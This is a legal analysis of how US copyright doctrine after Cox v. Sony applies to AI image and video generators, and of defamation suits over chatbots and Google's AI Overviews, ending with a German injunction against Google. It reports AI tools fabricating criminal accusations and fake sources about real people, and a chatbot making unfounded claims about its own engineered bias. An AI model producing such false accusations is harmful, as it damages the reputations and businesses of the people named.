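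She is largely right about companies that only supply connections. Companies that host other people's files still face direct and vicarious claims, and Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the safe harbour rules as an extra layer of protection. AI tool-makers have less to gain from following them, because the safe harbour for hosts covers material stored at a user's direction, and a picture generated by the provider's own model does not fit that description well.

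### Is the Court replacing knowledge with intent?

*Cox* follows two rulings that refused to hold companies liable for what their customers did. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued social media companies for hosting the group's propaganda and recommending it to users. The Court held that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong to help it succeed, and that the companies had given ISIS no special treatment. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers sold guns illegally. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and without those it needed to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

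All three rulings make general knowledge a weak basis for liability, but they differ on specific knowledge. In the terrorism and gun cases, a plaintiff who could link the defendant to a particular crime would have had a better argument that the defendant meant to help. In *Cox*, the music companies had evidence about particular internet connections, and the majority treated it as legally insufficient.

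Part of the reason is specific to copyright. The Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, and the Court was "loath to expand" a doctrine that judges had created. It cited *Central Bank* (1994), which held that investors cannot sue those who merely help a securities fraud, for the principle that Congress usually creates such liability expressly. This reasoning could weaken secondary liability where a statute is silent, but it gives courts no reason to require intent where a legislature has expressly made knowledge enough, as US export rules do.

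### Three image generators

Suppose a bakery owner asks an image generator for cheerful yellow helpers in dungarees, gets images that plainly show Minions, and prints them on her cake boxes. She is liable for direct infringement even if she did not recognise the characters. The table shows whether Universal, the studio behind them, could probably also sue the tool-maker, assuming the generator runs on the maker's own servers.

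| Route | General generator | Advertised with famous characters | Maker ignores repeated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Closed | **Open** | Closed without other evidence of encouragement |
| Tailored service | Closed | Closed if the tool has substantial lawful uses | Closed |
| Vicarious | Control likely, financial benefit doubtful | **Open** | Control likely, financial benefit doubtful |
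| Direct | Open if the maker caused the copy | Open if the maker caused the copy | Open if the maker caused the copy; damages may be higher |

The maker of a general image generator has encouraged nobody to draw Minions, and the tool has many lawful uses, so both ways of proving intent fail. Newspapers suing OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem. In March 2025, they won the right to pursue claims based on infringement by ChatGPT's users, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). After *Cox*, the newspapers gave up their "material contribution" claims, and in August 2026 Judge Sidney Stein permanently dismissed those claims. He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs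 leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Stein therefore never had to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot, but the newspapers evidently did not expect to win that argument.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator, in California. In July 2026, Midjourney argued that the contributory infringement claim must fail because there is no evidence that it displayed protected material or encouraged users to produce it, as Mealey's reports in *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied that *Cox* does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

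**MiniMax allegedly advertised its video generator with famous characters.** The same three studios have had more success against MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the Hailuo AI video generator. MiniMax called its product a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and, the studios say, advertised it with clips of their characters. It also allegedly sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to Kastner, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *AI Back in Court*. In May 2026, a judge let the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that he considered the targeted advertising sufficient to allege inducement. *Grokster* covers this kind of conduct, so if the studios prove it, MiniMax can be liable even if it didn't know about any particular user's video.

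Inducement does not require advertising. Three authors allege that the chipmaker NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading The Pile, a collection of training data that included about 196,640 books. NVIDIA argued that its AI development software, like Cox's internet service, is a general platform with many lawful uses. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that the judge looked at the scripts instead of the whole platform. He held that writing and distributing the scripts could be inducement, and could also be a service tailored to infringement, because the plaintiffs alleged that the scripts had no other purpose.

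The choice between the platform and the script could matter a great deal for image generators. A general-purpose generator easily passes the Betamax test. But if its maker also offers a small add-on trained to draw one cartoon character, and a court considers the add-on separately, the maker will have trouble naming a substantial lawful use for the add-on.

**The generator whose maker ignores reports.** Universal now writes to the maker twenty times, attaching the pictures of Minions and the prompts that produced them, and gets no reply. The maker has specific knowledge that its tool produces these pictures. In a defamation case, such reports can help the victim prove the required fault, but under *Cox* they do not establish contributory liability.

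Six days after *Cox*, a California judge ruled on a suit by the photographer Michael Grecco, who said Twitter had ignored more than 100 requests to take down his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the judge let all his copyright claims proceed and distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The contributory part of this ruling looks vulnerable. Thomas treated Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement, and he said that knowledge and insufficient action cannot be the only basis for liability. Sotomayor understood the majority to protect providers that sell to infringers "without lifting a finger". Universal's twenty letters are more useful on a direct claim, where they could help to show that the maker infringed wilfully and so raise the maximum award.

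### The routes that do not depend on intent

Vicarious liability requires no knowledge of the infringement, so a tool-maker can be liable even if it had no idea what its users were doing. Judge Eumi Lee explains in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the defendant must have both the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it.

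A company that runs a generator on its own servers can refuse a prompt or block a picture, so it will often meet the first requirement. Its control is much weaker once customers download the software. The judge in the NVIDIA case dismissed the vicarious claim, with permission to amend it, partly because the authors had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools but not that it could stop customers from using infringing material.

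The financial benefit in the second requirement can be small, but the infringement must help cause it, typically by attracting customers. In an earlier case, a flea market operator benefited from stalls selling counterfeit recordings because their customers also paid for admission, parking and snacks. This reasoning would fit people who subscribe to Hailuo to make Darth Vader videos better than people who pay a flat monthly fee for a general generator. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because Cox received no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court left that part of the decision unchanged.

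Lee took a broader view of financial benefit in the case before her. Two film companies accuse Meta of downloading their pornographic films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train its AI models. Lee held in June 2026 that better training data could draw customers to Meta's products, and that this was enough for the vicarious claim to proceed. She also let the contributory claim proceed, because the companies alleged that Meta had set up an algorithm and private cloud servers to obtain the files. Merely supplying servers and accounts would not have been enough under *Cox*. But the alleged infringers were Meta's own employees, and it would be hard to argue that customers subscribe to a general image generator because it can draw Minions.

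A claim of direct infringement doesn't require proof of the toolmaker's state of mind, but the court must treat the toolmaker as the one who made the copy. Whether courts do so matters far more since *Cox*. The MiniMax ruling let the studios pursue this claim as well, after their lawyers showed that Hailuo readily produced infringing images when prompted. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, argues in a suit by CNN that it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

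### Useful tools and indifferent makers

The best argument for the ruling is that almost any useful copying technology will have some users who infringe, and its maker will know it. If that knowledge were enough for liability, the Betamax might have disappeared from shops, even for people who used it lawfully. Internet providers would have had to choose between paying damages and disconnecting whole households, dormitories or hospitals because of one person's downloads. The technology trade association CCIA welcomed the ruling because it gives online businesses more clarity and certainty (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Welcomes Supreme Court Decision Expected to Rein in Dubious Copyright Liability*).

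Under *Cox*, makers of AI tools have less reason to avoid testing how often their models reproduce protected works, because a bad result does not by itself make them contributorily liable. They might still worry that a plaintiff would use the result to show wilfulness in a direct infringement case.

But under the ruling, a maker may know of a particular recurring infringement, be able to stop it cheaply, and still do nothing. Before the ruling, the law professor Bruce Boyden argued in a brief to the Court that knowledge was the proper mental state for contributory infringement, as it is for aiding and abetting (Boyden 2025). The American Intellectual Property Law Association also wanted to keep the material-contribution test, according to its *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

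The objection is stronger for AI generators than it was for Cox. Disconnecting a house cuts off everyone in it from everything online, while a filter that blocks images of Minions inconveniences the very few people who have a lawful use for those images. A rule that held companies liable only when they knew of specific infringement and could easily stop it would have left general-purpose tools on the market. California's federal courts had a similar rule. The Ninth Circuit's *17.21 Secondary Liability*, a model jury instruction, cites an earlier case in which the court considered whether a website had specific enough information to take "simple measures" against an infringement.

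Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* suggests that copyright owners may now pursue direct infringers more often. Among users of AI tools, these include people like the bakery owner, who is strictly liable even if she didn't recognise the picture. The tool's maker can argue that it never intended anyone to infringe, even if it has received twenty letters about the same picture.

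## Chatbots that invent crimes: Walters, Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River

After *Cox*, Universal's twenty letters would barely help a contributory copyright claim, but similar letters can determine the outcome of a defamation case. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages an identifiable person's reputation and reaches at least one other person. AI tools from OpenAI and Google have produced answers saying that a radio host embezzled money, that an activist faced accusations of rape, that a television producer murdered three women, and that a state attorney general was suing a solar company. All four victims sued. Their cases are hard to win in the United States because nobody has shown that anyone at either company wanted these answers.

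### What the First Amendment requires

In 1960, the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that got several facts wrong about how the police had treated protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury, although the advertisement did not name him. State law made the newspaper liable for damaging errors however careful it had been. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned the award. The Court reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will get some facts wrong, and that if they must guarantee every fact, they will keep quiet about things that are true. A public official must therefore prove actual malice, and the Court soon applied the same rule to public figures such as celebrities and prominent campaigners.

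Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and it doesn't require spite. The Court later explained recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. A newspaper that should have checked its story but never doubted it is only negligent. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

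Private individuals have to prove less to win a defamation suit. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court reasoned that private people have not sought public attention and cannot easily answer back in the press. It let states choose their own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as the standard requires some fault, and most states have chosen negligence. But a private plaintiff who proves only negligence must also show actual harm, because presumed damages, which a jury can award without proof of loss, require actual malice.

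The Supreme Court limited *Gertz* in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting agency had paid a 17-year-old to read bankruptcy filings. He mistook the bankruptcy of a builder's former employee for the builder's own, and the agency reported the error to five subscribers. The Court held that the report was not a matter of public concern, so the jury could presume damages without proof of actual malice. It is unsettled whether a state could drop the fault requirement altogether in such cases.

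A legislature would thus have little power to impose strict liability for chatbots' accusations of crime, because such accusations are usually a matter of public concern. It could argue that software has no freedom of speech to protect, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, early in a case, that a chatbot's output is speech. But the reasoning in *Sullivan* also concerns readers, who under strict liability would lose true answers along with false ones, much as the bookseller's customers would have lost lawful books in *Smith v. California*.

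### Walters, whose one reader did not believe it

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had defrauded the foundation and embezzled its funds. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either. Riehl confirmed within 90 minutes that the answer was false and never published it (Lambert 2025, *Defamation in the AI Age*).

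Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. She gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the answers contained contradictions and other red flags. Riehl had seen it produce "flat-out fictional responses" before. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also stresses Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. OpenAI's *Opening Brief ISO MSJ* (2024) argued these as two separate points, and Cason accepted both.

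Her second reason was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He was a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, but Cason held that he had not shown even negligence. He offered no testimony, documents or expert report on what OpenAI should have done differently. Instead, he argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that this standard would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for operating ChatGPT at all, whatever precautions it took.

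She was right about that argument, but her reasoning doesn't protect a toolmaker from a better-prepared plaintiff. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says the company was not even negligent because it "leads the industry" in reducing hallucinations, the invented facts that language models produce. Leading an industry is good evidence of care, but courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. An expert who identified an inexpensive precaution that OpenAI had omitted would have given Cason evidence of negligence to weigh.

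Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he could not get presumed damages on a matter of public concern without showing actual malice.

According to Lambert, this left open what happens if many people see the output, if the reader believes it, if the victim has reported it, or if the victim can point to lost money. Three suits against Google raise all of these questions.

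| Case | False claim | Fault to prove | Had the victim complained first? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Embezzlement | Neither actual malice nor negligence shown | No | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault, stalking, a shooting | Actual malice | **Yes**, before all 22 outputs | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Murder, a life sentence | Actual malice | **Yes**, before the later outputs | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, September 2026; complaint amended in October |
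| Wolf River v. Google | A state lawsuit over deceptive sales | Probably negligence | Unclear for the early losses | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026 |

### Starbuck, who wrote to the lawyers first

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, first complained in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard, later merged into Gemini, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, but two months later she told him that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

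Starbuck's lawsuit concerns 22 outputs, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Nine describe sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, or accusations of it, and four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others involve stalking a fictitious ex-wife and shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools also invented the sources they cited. Google has not argued that any of the outputs are true.

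Google asked the court to dismiss the suit because Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to third parties or actual malice. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments on 24 July. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could *possibly* win, a lower bar than the "plausible" claim that federal courts require. The ruling therefore does not find that Google is liable, or even that it probably is. Adams expressly took no view on whether Starbuck's claims are viable under the "murky waters" of defamation law in this area. Google had accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

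The most important part of the opinion is its rule that, when the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. The rule comes from *Sullivan*. The *Times* had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Supreme Court held that this did not show the newspaper knew of the errors, because the staff responsible for the advertisement had not looked at those files. By the same reasoning, a true biography of Starbuck somewhere in Gemini's training data would not show that Google knew its tool was wrong. Defamation law therefore rejects the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a court can combine what different employees know.

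Almost no case law covers who is responsible for a sentence that no employee wrote or approved. For that reason, and because managing an AI tool is "certainly a team effort," Adams could not say that Google's lawyers were the wrong people. She described one scenario that would support actual malice, in which the two letters identified the same 22 false claims and reached the people who police the tool's output, and those people did nothing although they could have stopped it.

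Nobody outside the two parties has seen the letters, and Starbuck did not attach them to his complaint. The letters also predate the 22 outputs, so they could have identified the claims in those outputs only if Google's tools had already produced earlier versions. That is plausible for the riot claim, which came up repeatedly, but less so for the shooting claim, which appears only in the last output.

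Starbuck also relies on much weaker evidence, the chatbot's statements about itself. He says it told him that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google executives disliked politically, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the chatbot on these points after complaining at length about how often its statements were false. Adams refused to disregard either statement. Claims Journal (2026) quotes her view that it was too early to "discount the possibility" that an AI tool can understand its own programming.

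At trial, these "admissions" should carry very little weight. A language model's account of its makers' motives comes from the same process that produced the fictitious ex-wife, and a leading question can easily prompt it. The figure of 2,843,917 is no more reliable for being exact, because models often invent exact numbers. Google's records would show how many people received each answer, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

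Adams's treatment of the invented sources is also open to doubt. Courts accept a fabricated source as evidence of actual malice because a reporter who makes one up knows that it is fake, but when Gemini makes one up, no person has that knowledge. The invention helps to prove negligence because it shows that the tool is unreliable, but it does not show what anyone at Google was thinking.

The case can now go to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended before discovery, when Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser.

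### Keene, who typed his name into a search engine

Jimmy Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997. He then worked as an FBI informant in prison to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and in return had his conviction expunged. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Keene, Google's AI Overviews stated in May and June 2025 that he was serving a life sentence without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The tool had apparently confused him with Hall. Two of these answers appeared in a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth".

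Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. In January 2026, according to Mealey's report *Google* (2026), the company told the court that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking an AI Overview as fact. Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago disagreed in September and let Keene sue over three of the four answers, but not the fourth, which stated only that he "was convicted of drug trafficking".

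Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Google said every AI Overview carries a warning that it "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyer had run test searches and found no warning, so Durkin left that dispute for later. Google also argued that users could have checked the Wikipedia page the answers linked to. Durkin thought a citation made an answer more believable, because a reader would assume the tool was summarising the page.

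He also explained why *Walters* was different. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, accepted its terms and received several signs that the answer was unreliable. Someone who types a name into Google wants facts, and Google says its search engine exists to connect people with "relevant and reliable information".

In a US defamation case, a disclaimer can change how a reasonable reader understands an answer, and it can serve as evidence that the company took care. Both arguments are weaker for search summaries. A general warning covers correct answers as well as false ones, so a reader who took it literally would have to distrust everything. A warning also doesn't prevent a claim from doing damage. A neighbour who says "I may be wrong, but I heard he killed three women" has still harmed the man's reputation. The warnings in *Walters* were effective because the answers themselves contained red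 flags and the reader already knew the tool made things up.

In *Starbuck*, Adams refused to take notice of Google's disclaimers without evidence of their wording, their prominence and who had seen them. She added that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement. The rule that defeated Walters on that point therefore does not apply everywhere.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice, and that Google had not yet responded. The new complaint lists further answers from 2026. One, dated 15 June, repeats almost word for word the claim he had complained about a year earlier, that he is serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Another, from late September, calls him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The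 Butner answer is far better evidence of actual malice, because Google had apologised for that claim, whereas "kingpin" is a new exaggeration of something with a basis in fact.

### Wolf River, which lost customers

The founders of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, discovered in September 2024 that Google's AI answers falsely stated that the state attorney general had sued the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the answers cited four sources, none of which mentioned the company. One was a real announcement by the attorney general about other solar firms. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit".

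In Wolf River's case, readers believed the tool's answers and acted on them. In March 2025, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, another cancelled one worth $39,680, and a non-profit withdrew projects worth about $174,000. In total, Wolf River identifies $388,000 in terminated contracts. It says that competitors mentioned the invented lawsuit to potential customers, and that some customers followed the tool's advice to complain to the attorney general.

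Wolf River is apparently not a public figure, so it probably needs to prove only negligence. The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that this and the lost contracts make its case "considerably stronger" than earlier ones. But Wolf River estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million, and the contracts it has identified account for less than 0.4% of even the lower figure. It will have to prove the rest from its sales records or ask for presumed damages, which would require it to prove actual malice.

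Google had the suit transferred to federal court, but it had missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court. No ruling on negligence appears to have been issued yet. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, told the *New York Times* that she expected companies to settle the cases they might lose. If she is right, courts will develop the law mainly by ruling on weak claims.

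### What a report changes

Before anyone complains, a tool-maker knows only in general that some answers will defame people. Walters tried to base actual malice on that general knowledge, arguing that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT for research while knowing that it hallucinated. Cason rejected this because nobody at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer Riehl received would probably be false.

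A complaint about a false claim gives the company specific knowledge of it. This matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper because courts judge actual malice at the time of publication. A newspaper has usually printed the story before it receives a complaint, so the complaint is weak evidence of what its staff thought beforehand. A chatbot writes the claim again for each new reader, and each repetition after a complaint is a new publication by a company that has been warned.

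The company still cannot know which answer will repeat the claim, but that may not matter. If one search in a hundred for Keene's name produces the murder claim, and people search for him a hundred times a day, the chance of a week without a repeat is 0.99<sup>700</sup>, or about 0.09%. A company that knows the claim is false and leaves the tool unchanged can then be practically certain of publishing it again.

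A letter calling a statement false does not prove that it is, however. Courts have held that a publisher need not believe a denial, since people who did something wrong also deny it. Google's alleged apologies to Keene are therefore stronger evidence of knowledge than Starbuck's letters, because they suggest that someone at Google checked and agreed that the statements were false. When an answer cites a page that doesn't support it, checking takes a minute, and a company that refuses to look may be deliberately avoiding the truth, which courts accept as evidence of actual malice.

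Keene would still have to show that the person who knew could do something about it. An apology from a customer service employee with no access to the system may not be enough. A company could try to exploit this by keeping complaints away from its engineers, though a court would probably treat that as evidence of recklessness.

### Can a company block a falsehood?

In *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023), Volokh proposed that once a victim reports a particular false claim, the company should have to take reasonable steps to stop its model from repeating it. This is less demanding than a general duty of care of the kind that Ayres and Balkin want, because the duty begins only when the victim's report gives the company knowledge of the specific claim.

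The crudest way to comply is to block a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a convicted briber, when in fact he had exposed the bribery. A name filter stops the false statements, but it also blocks everything true about the person and about everyone else with the same name. That makes it a poor remedy for a business like Wolf River, which wants customers to find it.

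Blocking a phrase is too narrow because the same false accusation can appear in different forms. According to PPC Land, Google's answers included claims that the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022, had sued it in March 2024, and had obtained judgments against a group of lenders that included it. A phrase filter can also remove true statements. If it removed any sentence containing "Keene" and "life sentence", it would delete the fact that Keene informed on a man serving a life sentence. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million over Bing attributing to him a conviction that actually belonged to a terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. A judge sent that dispute to private arbitration, so it produced no ruling on the merits.

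Changing the model itself is harder. In 2022, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which shows that developers can alter single facts. But such edits often fail to carry over to related questions. The model also generates many false accusations anew each time, from a name, a leading question and some partly relevant pages, so there is no stored fact to edit.

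A better method is to have a second model check any answer that mentions Keene for claims that he committed murder or is in prison. This catches reworded claims and distinguishes him from Hall. It would make some mistakes, but it costs little because it needs to run only on the few answers that name people who have complained. A company that did this promptly would have a good defence even if it missed an occasional false answer. Google told the *Times* that it "acted quickly to fix" the problem with Wolf River, but in November 2025 a search for complaints about Wolf River still produced the invented lawsuit.

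New accusations are a bigger difficulty. If Google had blocked the riot claim after the first of the 22 outputs to mention it, it would have prevented three more outputs with that claim, but not the false claim about a shooting. Google may also have learned from Starbuck's letters that its tools tended to invent crimes about him. That is more than general knowledge but less than specific knowledge of any one claim. A sensible rule would require the company to take more care with all criminal accusations against that person, for example by requiring a source that actually names him. It is much less certain that this knowledge amounts to actual malice, because Google could not have had serious doubts about a shooting story before its tools produced it.

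A politician could also abuse the complaint process by reporting a true statement about a conviction as false, and the company would find it cheaper to block the statement than to investigate. The actual malice rule gives some protection, since a company that honestly believes a statement can leave it up, but the negligence rule for private plaintiffs gives less. Companies could reduce the problem by asking complainants to show that the cited sources don't support the answer, as Keene and Wolf River could easily have done.

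None of this helps with the first publication. If Google first heard of the invented lawsuit when Wolf River sued, a duty to block would not cover any of the March 2025 cancellations listed above. A public figure has no remedy for the period before the company had notice unless someone there already doubted the claim. A private plaintiff can argue negligence, most plausibly that the company failed to check sources. In both *Keene* and *Wolf River*, the cited pages allegedly did not contain the accusation. Software that compared each accusation with its cited page could have caught these errors before anyone complained. If an expert testifies that this was practical in 2024, Wolf River will have the evidence of negligence that Walters lacked.

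Wolf River has also sued under Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which lets a court, without proof of intent to deceive, order a business to stop disparaging another with false statements. Such an order burdens speech less than damages for an honest mistake, though American judges are wary of banning speech in advance. The Munich Regional Court, by contrast, barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers, as UTS (2026) reports.

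### The user who repeats it

A person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the one who first made it. Lambert imagines a sports reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and reads that he was arrested for drunk driving. She prints the claim without checking it, but the arrested player was another man with the same name.

If the player is a private individual, the reporter is very likely negligent, because anyone who uses these tools at work should know that they make mistakes. If the player is well known, he has to prove that the reporter seriously doubted the story. The Supreme Court has said that a publisher's claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade if the story rests wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call. An unsourced chatbot answer is not much better, though a reporter who sincerely trusted it still has a defence.

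A warning that answers may be wrong helps the tool-maker argue that it took care, but it hurts the reporter's defense because it gave her a reason to doubt what she read. Newspapers can usually rely on a reputable news agency's reports without rechecking them, but a chatbot that comes with a warning to check its answers hardly qualifies as that kind of source.

AEI (2025), a think tank, expects that a victim is unlikely to win against the tool-maker but more likely to win against a newspaper that repeats the chatbot's claim. It considers this good policy because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors. That makes sense when a professional can check the chatbot's output before it reaches the public. It doesn't help Wolf River, whose customers read the answer at home and cancelled. No newspaper repeated the claim, so if Google is not liable, Wolf River has hardly anyone to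 sue.

### Why Section 230 may not protect the tool-maker

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most claims over what other people post on them. It forbids courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The protection can apply even after a service learns of a harmful post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man told AOL that someone was posting fake advertisements in his name for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. AOL was slow to act, but the court held that his reports did not make it liable.

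If chatbots had the same protection, reports from victims would be useless. The protection depends on whether the information comes from someone else. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search results had joined fragments of a legal document so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from a third party and Google had only shortened them automatically. An AI company could argue that its model also rearranges other people's text.

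That argument is weak for the claims in these cases. The attorney general's announcement did not mention Wolf River, and Wikipedia did not say that Keene had murdered anyone. The defamatory part came from Google's tool, which makes Google at least partly responsible for creating it. Section 230 fits better when a chatbot accurately quotes a false accusation from a blog. A summary that repeats the blog's accusation in new words falls between these two situations, and the outcome is hard to predict.

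Courts are beginning to draw a similar line for advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cites a federal ruling in *Bouck*, a case against Meta. The court considered an allegation that Meta's AI tools had generated the text and images in advertisements. It found this stronger than an earlier plaintiff's allegation that Meta had only optimised how advertisements looked.

Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments against Starbuck, and OpenAI did not win on it in *Walters*. Companies with a promising immunity defense usually raise it at the start, before they have to pay for discovery, though the lawyers here may want to avoid an early ruling against them.

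The section could still protect a user who pastes a chatbot's answer into a web forum. It covers users as well as services, and California's highest court has applied it to a woman who reposted another person's article online. If the chatbot's maker is the content provider, the user can argue that the information came from "another" provider. The argument is weaker if the user's own prompt suggested the accusation, and it would not protect a printed newspaper. If it succeeds, the victim would have to sue the chatbot's maker and prove what its staff knew.

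## The German ruling on Google's AI Overviews: an order to stop without proof of fault

In Germany, someone falsely accused by an AI tool can get a court order making the tool's maker stop, without proving what anyone there knew. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court made such an order against Google, whose AI Overviews had linked two publishers to subscription scams. The order doesn't compensate the publishers for any customers they lost. In Delaware, by contrast, Starbuck still has to prove what Google's staff were thinking.

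### Two publishers and a suggested search

One of the publishers is a Munich company that sells the books and magazines of twelve imprints through an online shop. It owns the other, which publishes mainly on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". The official text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), describes what followed. LG stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court.

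A search on 20 January 2026 produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It included claims that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money that customers had already paid, and often changed names to make themselves hard to identify. Six days later, a second overview added a claim about bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that never took place. The tool also gave this advice, as translated in SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026): "If you receive unjustified demands, do not pay".

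The tool had confused the publishers with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, the usual first step in such a dispute in Germany, demanding a signed undertaking to stop, with a penalty for any breach. Google replied to the emailed copy that it could not process complaints at that address. It referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, a search still produced much the same overview. Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the April hearing, the overviews had changed, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

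Google had not signed the undertaking, and the court granted an interim injunction. The injunction banned eight of the ten statements that the first publisher had complained about. Each breach could lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of Google's managers. The court did not ban the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because it did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publisher had not shown that it was false. The remaining statement appeared in neither overview.

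### Author or noticeboard

The order rests on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets property owners stop interference with their property. German courts also apply it to reputation. They use the term "interferer" for the person who must stop. A direct interferer causes the harm by their own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm that someone else causes. Neither has to be at fault. If a customer pins a defamatory note to a café's noticeboard, the customer is a direct interferer and the café owner may be an indirect one.

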